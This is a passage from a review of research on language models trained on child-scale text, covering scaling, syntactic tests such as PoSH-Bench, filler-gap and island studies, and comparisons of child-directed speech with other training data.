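- **More passes.** With 10 million words, going from 10 passes to 146 lowered a causal model's BLiMP score from 70.1% to 63.1%. With 100 million words, going from 10 to 50 lowered it from 79.7% to 74.6%.
- **More parameters.** Larger models helped up to a point that depended on the text and the test. With 10 million words the best standard model had about 29 million parameters, and with 100 million words it had 1.2 billion. Beyond the best size, the error on the training text kept falling while test scores fell too, which is a sign of memorising.
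- **More rounds through the same block.** This raised the average over three tests by 0.7 points with 10 million words and 0.5 with 100 million. The recursive models used about 15 times and 6 times as much computation as the standard ones. Going beyond 16 rounds made the smaller model slightly worse.

GPT-BERT succeeded in 2024 despite going over its 100 million words more than 200 times. It trained mostly by filling in blanks that changed with each pass, which may have protected it from the loss that extra passes cause. Memorising also depends on the training settings. The same paper describes how Kim and colleagues (2026) kept large networks without the usual memorising by using much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and combining several separately trained models.

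Training at this scale takes little computation. With 10 million words, the recursive model took 21 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 9 for the standard model, so a university can handle the extra work. With 100 million words, the largest recursive model needed 64 processor-hours, compared with about 18 for the standard model. For the masked version, learning to split words took about five times as many processor-hours as ordinary training.

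### Billions and trillions of words

The experiments above use at most 100 million words, and some gains change even between 10 million and 100 million. Learned splitting improved the causal model's results on the GLUE tasks at 10 million words but hurt them slightly at 100 million. Charpentier and Samuel warn that GPT-BERT's results may not hold outside the BabyLM limits.

Some of the problems these methods solve get smaller as text and models grow. Memorising matters less when a model can train on new text instead of repeating old text. Token tables take up most of a tiny model but only a small part of a large one. Causal models learn from every token on each pass, which is an advantage when there may be only one pass. Kosmopoulou and colleagues give this as one reason causal models dominate among the largest systems.

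Developers already use other methods on large models, but for different purposes. Mixtures of experts save computation, and distillation produces smaller copies of big models. Google trained T5 and UL2 to fill in blanks, using far more text than BabyLM allows. The shifted prediction in GPT-BERT came from work that adapted existing causal models to represent whole texts as lists of numbers. These uses show that the techniques work in large models, but not that they reduce the number of words a large model needs.

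Veitsman and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia suggests that a developer who can get more real text should usually do so. The methods matter most for languages with little written text, and they could matter to the largest developers if good human writing runs short. To find out whether a method still helps with much more text, researchers would need to train one model design with and without that single change on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion words, and see whether the difference in performance persists.

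## Tests of grammar rules that children's input is said not to reveal

A model can score above 80% on BLiMP and still get the disputed rules wrong, because many of BLiMP's sentence pairs test things that ordinary text illustrates constantly, such as subject-verb agreement. Several groups have directly tested the rules behind the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They train models on about as much text as a child hears, then test them on the few kinds of sentence for which the correct rule and a simpler, wrong one give different results.

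### Yes/no questions with two auxiliaries

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, studied the standard example. They trained causal models on about 8.5 million words of speech to North American children from the CHILDES archive, slightly less than the 10 to 33 million words they estimate American children hear by age three. Ten of the models were transformers and ten were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. Neither design has built-in rules about phrases or clauses. Both predicted unseen speech better than a program that counts sequences of up to five words, and both did well on many of the grammar tests in Zorro.

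For the main test, the team wrote statements with two auxiliaries, such as "The girl who has taken a cake did smile" (an invented example). They turned each statement into six questions by copying either auxiliary to the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from its original place.

| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Main | Did the girl who has taken a cake smile? (correct) |
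| Main | None | Did the girl who has taken a cake did smile? |
| Main | First | Did the girl who taken a cake did smile? |
| First | First | Has the girl who taken a cake did smile? |
| First | Main | Has the girl who has taken a cake smile? |
| First | None | Has the girl who has taken a cake did smile? |

Both LSTMs and transformers most often gave the highest probability to "Has the girl who has taken a cake smile?" It differs from the correct question only in its first word, so a model must connect that word with the verb at the end of the sentence to reject it. The correct question was the second least common choice. A learner who knew to front the main auxiliary but sometimes left a copy in its original position would produce only the top two questions in the table. One of those two got the highest probability 26% of the time with LSTMs and 27% with transformers, compared with the 33%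 expected from picking at random.

The rule relates a question to a statement, but this test shows the model only questions. So the team also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real conversations, such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" The networks nearly always produced the right first word for ordinary questions they had not seen. When a relative clause put another auxiliary before the main one, their questions matched the "move the first auxiliary" rule more often than the correct one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they began the question with the same word regardless of its position in the statement, a pattern that neither side of the old debate had paid much attention to.

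Some of these networks had first learned to predict words on the whole CHILDES text, which exposed them to its other constructions. If children work out the question rule from indirect evidence, this training should have helped. It made the LSTMs modestly more likely to use the correct rule, but the transformers less likely.

Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner probably needs some bias towards hierarchical structure. They accept that another general-purpose learner might succeed, but think this less likely because LSTMs and transformers are the best general learners of word patterns available. They also point out that transcripts leave out intonation, sights and interaction, any of which might carry clues. Earlier studies, using different tests and models, had found good scores on yes/no questions after training on large amounts of internet text. It was therefore also possible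 in 2023 that 8.5 million words were too few.

### Questions that leave a gap

In "What did the fox grab?", the word "what" stands for the thing grabbed, and the place after "grab" where that thing would normally appear is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. A sentence with one must have the other, and the gap cannot be inside certain parts of a sentence, called islands, if its filler is outside them. No one tells a child that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong, and the sentences a child hears never show that it is.

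Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained GPT-2 models on the BabyLM texts of 10 million and 100 million words and tested them on sets of four sentences, as in this invented set:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the fox grabbed at night. | *I know what the fox grabbed a hen at night. |
| No filler | *I know that the fox grabbed at night. | I know that the fox grabbed a hen at night. |

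The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. If S is a model's surprisal at the words that show whether there is a gap, the score is

[S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

Suppose the surprisal of "a hen" is 9 after "what" and 6 after "that", while the surprisal of "at night" directly after "grabbed" is 4 with "what" and 8 with "that". The score is (9 − 6) − (4 − 8) = 7, so the filler "what" has made a filled position less expected and a gap more expected. Inside an island the score should shrink, because "what" cannot belong to a gap there.

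By this measure, the 10-million-word model showed no statistically significant learning of any construction. The 100-million-word model linked fillers to missing objects, even with a relative clause in between, and respected islands formed by "whether" when the team averaged surprisal over the whole clause. It did not respect islands formed by clauses beginning with words such as "after". Two stronger BabyLM entries were better overall at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but by the interaction score they also ignored the islands. With 15 or 20 passes over the training data, models learned some constructions but lost others. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, passed most but not all of the tests.

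The test used only 20 sets of sentences for each construction, so it could have missed small effects. Several of the small model's results fell just short of significance.

Rarer constructions complicate the rule. A gap inside an island, called a parasitic gap, is sometimes acceptable if there is another gap outside the island. "I know who the attempt to call will annoy you soon" is bad, but "I know who the attempt to call will annoy soon" is acceptable, because "who" is now also the person annoyed. In across-the-board movement, both phrases joined by "and" must have the gap, so "I know who Ann saw yesterday and will hug today" is fine, but "I know who Ann saw yesterday and will hug you today" is not.

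*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) used these constructions to answer Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's argument that neural networks can learn from text how fillers and gaps work, including islands. Lan and colleagues tested seven models, from Yedetore and colleagues' networks up to GPT-3, on thousands of sentences of each type. They counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical continuation ("soon") even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("you"). GPT-3 got 41% right on parasitic gaps and 72% on across-the-board movement. The other models got at most 18% and 30%.

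A model might score badly on this just because "annoy you" is a much more common phrase than "annoy soon". The team therefore also tested whether a filler earlier in the sentence made the gap relatively more likely, as the interaction score does. Most models improved, but only the two trained on more than 100 billion tokens did convincingly well. The Wikipedia models, trained on 90 million tokens, failed. Lan and colleagues equate that amount with eight years of listening, but at the average rate in the Denver recordings it would take about 19 years, so these models had more text than a young child hears.

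*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared large models' ratings of sentences with people's and found the opposite order of difficulty. The models handled parasitic gaps robustly but were less consistent on across-the-board movement. Results on such rare constructions evidently depend a good deal on how researchers test them.

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the model or its training text caused the poor results. They added 200 simple examples to the Wikipedia text, about one sentence in 15,000, and retrained their transformer. Its score on the filler comparison rose from 57% to 97% for across-the-board movement and from 14% to 66% for parasitic gaps. The percentage of correct continuations stayed low, at 36% and 5%. They take the improvement as tentative evidence that ordinary text has too few examples to teach these patterns, though they did only one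 training run. The result also shows that a general-purpose learner needs few examples, so it matters how many a child hears. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, have started to measure this with software that automatically finds filler-gap sentences in CHILDES.

Chang and colleagues tried the same remedy on islands with less success, and took this as a sign that models lack biases that children are born with. But the smaller text already had more than 4,000 sentences of the type they added, and the larger had more than 20,000, so their 100 extra sentences were an increase of about 2% and 0.5%. The new sentences also contained no fillers or gaps, so models could learn little about the island rule from them. For example, "He trusted Jack after the game ended" is equally compatible with the rule and its absence.

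All these tests measure a model's probabilities. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) instead altered the internal states of models trained on limited text, to see whether they use the same mechanisms for different filler-gap constructions. The results suggest that common and rare constructions may share one representation, as linguists would expect in people, but that models need far more input than children to develop it.

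### Removing a construction from the text

Researchers can add examples of a construction to a model's training text to measure the effect of direct evidence. To test what a model can learn without that evidence, they delete every example of the construction and train a new model on the remaining text.

Patil and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen grammatical phenomena by filtering examples of each out of English Wikipedia before training models on it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the method, gives the example of subjects that contain a prepositional phrase, like "The dogs near the gate bark". A model trained without any such subjects has to judge them from what it learned about shorter subjects and about prepositional phrases elsewhere. Filtering had little effect on the judgments of either transformers or LSTMs. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied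 phrases like "a beautiful five days", where a singular "a" comes before a plural noun. They tested specific hypotheses about which more common constructions help a model accept this one.

These studies establish that indirect evidence exists without showing in general what it consists of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for it among 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, with no hypothesis about what they would find. For each of Patil's fifteen phenomena they measured how badly a trained model did on some of BLiMP's pairs, and estimated how much worse it would do without a given training sentence:

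change in error ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ · H⁻¹ · g

N is the number of sentences. The lists of numbers g and q give the directions in which the training sentence and the grammar test push the model's parameters. H⁻¹ corrects for differences in how much the same push affects each parameter. If the two pushes are in the same direction, the sentence was helping. The team ranked sentences by a scaled version of the formula's value, so that a few sentences with large pushes would not dominate. It then discarded direct examples of the phenomenon and kept the 60,000 most helpful of the rest.

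They then retrained from scratch without those 60,000 sentences, 2.5% of the text. Accuracy on pairs they had set aside fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all fifteen phenomena and all five models they started from, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of 12. Sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test mattered less. One sentence that helped with matching "themselves" to the right noun was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Unlike the direct examples, it has no relative clause, but its subject does contain another noun, "ESPN", that "themselves" does not refer to.

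For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them hurt performance less than removing the indirect ones. The comparison was uneven, though, because the team picked the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. A fairer conclusion is that most of the support for these judgments comes from outside the construction being judged, since direct examples made up at most 34% of the most influential sentences for any phenomenon.

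The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about children. The text is adult and written, and the final test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used to choose the sentences, so some of the loss may concern the templates more than the grammar. Dai and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which used invented words for tighter control, as finding weak generalisation from indirect evidence. By contrast, Rozner et al. (2025) found that masked models from the 2024 BabyLM round, trained on child-scale text, learned a variety of constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

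### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues combined child-scale text, removal of direct evidence and the rules that nativists actually cite. Their test, PoSH-Bench, covers four of these rules:

- **Question formation** uses the yes/no questions described above, with three kinds of relative clause inside the subject.
- **Islands** come in three kinds: clauses that begin with words like "after", "whether" clauses and relative clauses.
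- **Binding** decides which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to. The noun has to be in the same clause, and it has to be the whole subject of that clause and not just part of it.
- **"Wanna"** can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

These divide into nine subtypes, with 500 minimal pairs each. The team trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller texts were each about three quarters transcribed speech, and the rest was simple stories, books and encyclopedia articles. The team trained three models at each size, each from different random starting values.

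The team also prepared a version of the three smaller training texts without direct evidence for the grammar rules. They parsed the text automatically and deleted every question with a relative clause on its subject, and every sentence where two or more nouns or pronouns come before a word like "himself". They designed the deletion rules to remove more than necessary. When they checked 1,000 suspicious sentences for each rule, they found no remaining evidence for question formation and six sentences bearing on binding. Islands and "wanna" have no direct evidence to delete, because no sentence that people say shows that another is forbidden. The team left the 100-million-word text unfiltered, since it is more than a child hears in early childhood.

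The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the transformers preferred the grammatical sentence.

| Rule | Direct evidence | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Removed | 68 | 72 | 72 | |
| | Kept | 68 | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Question formation | Removed | 56 | 55 | 54 | |
| | Kept | 55 | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Binding | Removed | 53 | 58 | 65 | |
| | Kept | 53 | 57 | 62 | 73 |
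| "Wanna" | Removed | 78 | 70 | 85 | |
| | Kept | 65 | 62 | 75 | 92 |

After training on 10 million words with no direct evidence, the transformers scored above chance on all four rules. Their scores on islands, binding and "wanna" improved as the text grew. On question formation they did not improve, and after 100 million words they were no better than guessing. Ten times as much text therefore did not help with question formation, which answers the doubt about Yedetore and colleagues' experiment, at least for this design.

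Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. It made no real difference to the scores for question formation or binding, the two rules it bears on. The largest change was a drop in the scores for "wanna". Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting questions had raised the proportion of sentences containing "wanna", but the filter removed less than 0.3% of the sentences, too few to change that proportion much. The scores for "wanna" also varied by more than 10 points between runs at some sizes, so chance is a likelier explanation.

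The averages conceal large differences between subtypes. The table compares 10 million words without direct evidence and 100 million words with it.

| Subtype | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island: "after" clause | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 74 | 94 |
| Island: "whether" clause | What did the girl see that he likes? | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 94 | 85 |
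| Island: relative clause | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 37 | 65 |
| Question: "who" is the subject | Will the man who did read leave? | Did the man who read will leave? | 62 | 58 |
| Question: "who" is the object | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 54 | 48 |
| Question: "who" left out | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? | 52 | 50 |
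| Binding: same clause | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 61 | 91 |
| Binding: whole subject | The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | The boy said the girl's dad likes herself. | 45 | 55 |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | 78 | 92 |

After 100 million words, the transformers had nearly mastered the clause restriction on "herself" but performed close to chance on the requirement that it refer to the whole subject. The "whether" island was the easiest test for models trained on the least text, but it may not test islands much at that stage, because "see that" is far more common than "see whether". A model could also prefer "When do you wanna laugh?" because it has learned that "laugh" doesn't take an object, without having learned any restriction on "wanna".

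Yang and colleagues' simplest comparison, a program that only counts sequences of up to five words, supports this suspicion. Trained on the same texts, with 10 million words and no direct evidence, it scored 61% on question formation and 77% on "wanna", no more than a point below the transformer on either. It did clearly worse than the transformer on islands (58%) and binding (45%). So the transformers' above-chance scores on question formation and "wanna" at 10 million words are not evidence that they had learned anything about sentence structure. A statistical test on thousands of template sentences can show that a score of 56% is above the 50% expected by chance, but it does not show what caused the difference.

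Language models can learn to judge these pairs. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on question formation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every subtype when asked which sentence was grammatical.

### Adding biases to the learner

If a plain transformer lacks something that children have, adding it should close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three additions, training each model for ten passes over 10 million words.

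The model trained for its first 2,000 steps on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and then on English. Matching brackets over a distance resembles matching a verb to its subject across a relative clause. The bracket training gives the model practice with nested structure but no information about English grammar.

**Attention guided by sentence trees.** An automatic parser built a tree for each training sentence, showing which words depend on which others. The model learned to direct its attention according to distance in that tree, where a subject and its verb are neighbours even if a relative clause separates them in the sentence. Of the three, this gives the model by far the most help, since a child would have to find these trees unaided or be born expecting them.

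**A fading preference for recent words.** Young children have limited working memory, and the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that this helps them by keeping their attention on small pieces of language. The team subtracted a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word:

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × distance in words

Here t is the pass number. On the first pass, a word ten places back loses 6 points, which divides its weight by about 400 relative to the current word. On the fifth pass it loses 0.8 points, which roughly halves its weight, and by the tenth pass the penalty is almost gone.

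On BLiMP, Zorro and a similar general test, tree-guided attention gave the best results, followed by the preference for recent words. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and no addition helped with everything. Tree-guided attention helped with question formation and binding, while brackets combined with the preference for recent words helped with islands.

The tree-guided model did not do well on every test, though a nativist might have expected it to, because the question rule, the binding rules and islands all refer to the tree. This suggests that a learner needs both the right kind of structure and knowledge of which rules refer to it. But the study tried only one way of supplying trees, on the smallest text, with one set of training settings. The team did not search for better ones, and reports that an alternative design might give a different pattern.

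### Two readings, and the comparison with children

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only way to learn these rules. The argument for that claim says a learner without innate syntax could not find the rules from a child's amount of text without direct evidence, so a model that makes even some progress under those conditions counts against it. By this standard, the results on islands formed by "after" clauses are strong support for Yang and colleagues' position, and the results on binding within a clause are fair support. The results on question formation, an example the argument has relied on for half a century, offer no support.

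The same results also don't explain how children learn so quickly. The transformers levelled off at about 73% on binding after 100 million words, while children reach about 90% by age six, when the average Denver child has heard roughly 28 million. The rules could still be learnable in principle, but these models lack something, whether knowledge of grammar, a more general bias, or information that transcripts leave out. Bazin and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiments neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that innate grammar is necessary.

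Yang and colleagues collected children's scores from earlier studies. The last column gives their transformers' scores after training on 30 million words, close to the number a six-year-old has heard, with direct evidence left in the text.

| Rule | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 30 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island: "after" clause | 67% at 3 | 78% at 4 | 86% |
| Island: relative clause | 55% at 3 to 4 | 93% at 4 to 5 | 61% |
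| Question formation | 38% at 3 to 4½ | 80% at 4½ to 6 | 53% |
| Binding | 58% at 4 to 4½ | 89% at 6 to 6½ | 57% |

The models score higher than four-year-olds on one kind of island and far lower than five- and six-year-olds on everything else. The percentages are not quite comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys or gestures, while the models only had to give one of two strings a higher probability. Chance is 50% for the models, but a child who has to make up a whole question can go wrong in many ways, so a child's 38% may reflect more knowledge than a model's 53%.

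Children and models are easier to compare by the kind of mistake they make than by the number. Yedetore and colleagues point out that children who get these questions wrong usually say something like "Did the girl who has taken a cake did smile?", moving the right auxiliary but failing to delete it from its old place. Children very rarely produce questions that follow the "move the first auxiliary" rule. The networks trained on CHILDES seldom preferred the children's typical error, and more than 70% of the time they chose a question formed by a rule that depends at least partly on word order.

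## Child-directed speech, order of presentation, pictures and conversation as training input

The networks that got yes/no questions wrong had learned from transcripts alone. Children may be able to learn language from so few words partly because adults talk to them simply, often about things they can both see, and respond to what the children say. To test this, researchers keep the amount of text roughly fixed and change the kind of text, the order in which a model reads it, or what accompanies it, such as pictures or conversation.

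### Speech to children compared with other text

Much of this work responds to BabyBERTa, which Huebner and colleagues trained in 2021 on about 5 million words of speech to children. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its results. On Zorro, BabyBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa did after training on 30 billion words. The same design learned less from an equal amount of Wikipedia text, but it learned most from written text adapted for children, so even this early result did not show that conversation in particular was what helped.

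Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five kinds of text by training GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on about 24.5 million words of each. One kind was TinyDialogues, conversations with children that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for the study. The table gives the percentage correct on Zorro, and the correlation between the models' and people's judgments of how similar two words are.

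| Training text | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 0.24 | 58.4 | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5 | 0.42 | 78.5 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 | 60.8 | 0.34 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 | 62.6 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 0.42 | 59.4 | 0.30 |

GPT-2 models trained on real conversations with children did no better on grammar than those trained on Wikipedia, and did worse on word similarity than those trained on any other dataset. Models trained on the mixture of sources did best on grammar and tied for best on word similarity.

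The RoBERTa columns deserve less weight. BabyBERTa is the same type of model and scored 79% on Zorro after training on about a fifth as much speech to children, so RoBERTa's score of 58% suggests a problem with the training settings. The 20-point lead of TinyDialogues may also be partly due to formatting, because the team gave the model one whole synthetic conversation at a time but cut the other texts into blocks of 512 tokens.

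Padovani and colleagues matched CHILDES and Wikipedia for size in English (4.3 million words), French (2.3 million) and German (3.8 million). They measured the percentage of correct answers their GPT-2 models gave on BLiMP, Zorro and a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects.

| Test | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, English | 61 | 61 |
| Zorro, English | 76 | 69 |
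| Agreement, English | 60 | 71 |
| Agreement, French | 64 | 80 |
| Agreement, German | 69 | 81 |
| Agreement with balanced vocabulary, English | 63 | 72 |
| Agreement with balanced vocabulary, French | 78 | 86 |
| Agreement with balanced vocabulary, German | 73 | 83 |

A test can favour one text through its choice of words. The word "author" occurs twice in the English CHILDES text and 673 times in the Wikipedia text, while "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in CHILDES and 5 times in Wikipedia. For the last three rows, the team therefore rewrote the agreement test using only words that occur in both texts, drawn from ten frequency bands so that rare and common words were both represented. Those rows use bands based on CHILDES frequencies, and a second version of the test used Wikipedia frequencies. The Wikipedia models scored higher on both versions in all three languages, by 8 to 21 points.

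Vocabulary therefore explains some of the disagreement between studies, but the grammar being tested matters too. About 40% of the English speech to children consists of questions, and Padovani and colleagues found that the CHILDES models' advantage on Zorro came partly from pairs involving questions. Agreement tests often put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "the author next to the guard laughs". Sentences in the CHILDES text average six words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia, so fewer of them probably separate the subject from the verb in this way.

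The amount of text may matter as well. GPT-2 scored 7 points higher on Zorro when trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES than on the same amount of Wikipedia, but the two sources tied in Feng and colleagues' experiment, which used almost six times as much text. Models may learn common patterns quickly from repetitive text and then have less left to learn from it. CHILDES is more repetitive than Wikipedia. Distinct three-word sequences make up 28% of all three-word sequences in its English text, compared with 68% in Wikipedia. Gelderloos and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 in models trained on sound recordings. Speech to children helped early in training, but models trained on speech to adults generalised better in the end.

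Other results are mixed. Salhan and colleagues (2024) found that training on speech to children worked better than training on Wikipedia in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. Padovani and colleagues had found the opposite in French and German. Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that pre-training on simpler text made models more likely to adopt the main-clause rule for questions. Bazin and colleagues note that the PoSH-Bench models also did better with a largely spoken mixture than with Wikipedia, but they found no consistent pattern across the studies they reviewed.

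### Finishing sentences and learning verbs

The grammar tests above all require a model to choose between two finished sentences. Some linguists think children learn language by using it, and that speech to children helps by supplying frames, common sentence openings with a slot to fill, such as "Give me the ___". *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this by having small models complete frames.

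They trained the same Llama-style model separately on five texts of 10 million words each. Two of the texts came from web pages filtered for educational value, one of them limited to sentences of six words or fewer. The prompts were 50 frames from children's own speech and 50 from web text, excluding frames that were common in the training texts so that models could not recall them. Each model completed each frame three times, and another language model judged whether each completion was acceptable. The team had checked these judgments against experts' ratings.

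| Training text | Acceptable, children's frames | Acceptable, web frames | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 93 | 44 | 64 | 74 |
| TinyDialogues | 91 | 62 | 61 | 69 |
| BabyLM mixture | 81 | 38 | 67 | 81 |
| Web pages | 44 | 21 | 68 | 77 |
| Web pages, short sentences | 60 | 38 | 62 | 69 |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two kinds of test. The web model did best on BLiMP and worst at finishing sentences, even ones that began like its own training text. The models trained on conversation also learned to finish sentences sooner. After a tenth of their training, the CHILDES model completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web model wrote "be a few of the world".

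Acceptable here means only that a single sentence has no errors, and short, simple sentences are easier to get right. The web model's completions settled at 15 to 20 words, and the CHILDES model's were much shorter. Length cannot fully explain the gap, because the model trained on short web sentences also produced short completions and still did much worse than the CHILDES model. Its training text contained 341,476 distinct words, compared with 25,104 in TinyDialogues, so conversation may be easy to imitate because its vocabulary is small. Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe the minimal-pair tests as measuring comprehension, but a model can give the right sentence a higher probability without understanding either one.

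The gap also concerns the early stages of learning to write, and the models made only three passes over their text. A model trained on CHILDES is plainly better at sounding like a small child's conversation partner. This is useful evidence about children's first sentences but weak evidence about how they acquire the rest of the grammar.

Speech to children might also help models learn word meanings. You et al. (2021) argued that it is especially good for learning verb meanings without syntax, based on 32 verbs and a simple model of which words occur together. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026). They trained separate GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, conversations between adults, the written part of the British National Corpus, and Wikipedia. They then tested whether each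 model preferred a real sentence, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool", to a copy with the verb replaced (here by "try").

The team also trained models on copies of each text with the words in every sentence shuffled, which removes most English syntax but keeps the words that occur together. The accuracy of the model trained on speech to children fell from 92.9% to about 80%. The drop was larger for the models trained on written text, by 3.2 points for the British National Corpus and 1.2 for Wikipedia. The model trained on adult conversation fell about as much as the one trained on speech to children, so shuffling seems to do less harm to conversation in general. Shuffling also disrupts short sentences less than long ones, which may be enough to explain these small differences.

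### Recordings from single homes, and invented conversations

These studies pool transcripts from many families, but each child hears only a few people. Feng and Frank trained separate models for 16 children who had worn head cameras, each on 100,000 words from one child's home. Each model predicted new speech from its own home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from the model's training text. Many of these were probably names and household terms, though some may have been transcription errors.

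Models trained on different children's data hardly differed on Zorro. Mixing speech from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, improved prediction of speech pooled from all the homes but did not clearly improve grammar. At this scale, the home a model learns from affects its vocabulary much more than its score on grammar tests.

Researchers who need more conversation than families have recorded can have a large model invent it, as Feng and colleagues did with TinyDialogues. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared its conversations with real ones from homes, classrooms and adult phone calls. Word variety and the share of concrete words were close to those in real talk. Sentence structure was not:

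- Between 31% and 46% of real utterances were fragments without a verb phrase. In the synthetic conversations the share was 30% at age two and at most 5% at older ages.
- Sentences with two or more predicates made up 9% to 27% of real utterances and 51% to 83% of synthetic ones at most ages.
- Consecutive turns were much closer in meaning in the synthetic conversations, which lacked the changes of subject and half-answers of real talk.

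TinyDialogues did as well as or better than CHILDES in both Feng and colleagues' comparison and the frame-completion test. These results show engineers that clean, varied text in simple words is good training material, but because of this difference, they are poor evidence about what real speech to children provides. Bunzeck and Padovani also report a pilot in which further training on real dialogues brought a small model's invented conversations closer to natural ones.

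### Ordering text from simple to complex

Children hear simpler sentences first. Many BabyLM entrants have likewise ordered a model's training text from simple to complex, which is called curriculum learning. They have measured complexity by sentence length, vocabulary variety and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree. Bazin and colleagues report that these orderings did not consistently raise scores.

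Feng and colleagues tested whether it helps to train a model on conversations in the order children hear them. They sorted CHILDES conversations by the child's age, divided them into five parts, and trained GPT-2 ten times on each part before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6% on Zorro with the youngest children first, 77.6% with the oldest first, and 76.9% in random order. These differences are little larger than the variation between runs, and word-similarity scores were almost identical. About 90% of the CHILDES text involves children aged two to five, so reordering it may have changed little. But TinyDialogues is spread evenly over ages 2, 5, 10 and 15, and order made no clear difference there either.

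The order of utterances within a conversation mattered slightly more. When the team shuffled them, GPT-2's Zorro score after training on CHILDES fell from 78.3% to 77.3%, and its word-similarity score dropped more. Utterances in CHILDES average about four words, so a model needs the neighbouring ones to learn how words relate to each other. Shuffling had almost no effect on the synthetic conversations, whose longer utterances each contain more context.

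More recent entrants use the model to order its training text, for example by selecting the text that most influences its current predictions. Bazin and colleagues say that such strategies have a substantial effect. They count methods that choose which words to hide as a form of ordering, but one of these, Edman and Fraser's method of hiding the hardest tokens, gained only half a point on BLiMP. These methods also have no obvious counterpart in a child's life, because parents may simplify sentences for a two-year-old but don't choose them by calculating their effect on the child's brain.

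### Pictures and video

No entry in BabyLM's picture track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 averaged 26.7 on the picture tests, against 49.3 and 49.7 for the two baselines. Charpentier and colleagues report that a workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a model that adjusts how much it uses the picture for each token. Ganescu and colleagues also argued that the track limited models' performance, because teams had to use image data that another network had already processed.

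The 2025 baselines allow a rough comparison with models trained only on text. The better picture model scored 55.8 on the language tests, and a plain GPT-2 with the same total exposure, a billion words, scored 55.4. The similar scores don't rule out a benefit from pictures, because the two models read different text. Half of the picture model's 100 million words were image captions, which replaced half the conversations, stories and articles. The pictures could have helped enough to make up for the poorer text.

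Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered less than 1% of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, without labels or built-in knowledge of objects or words. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's world, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

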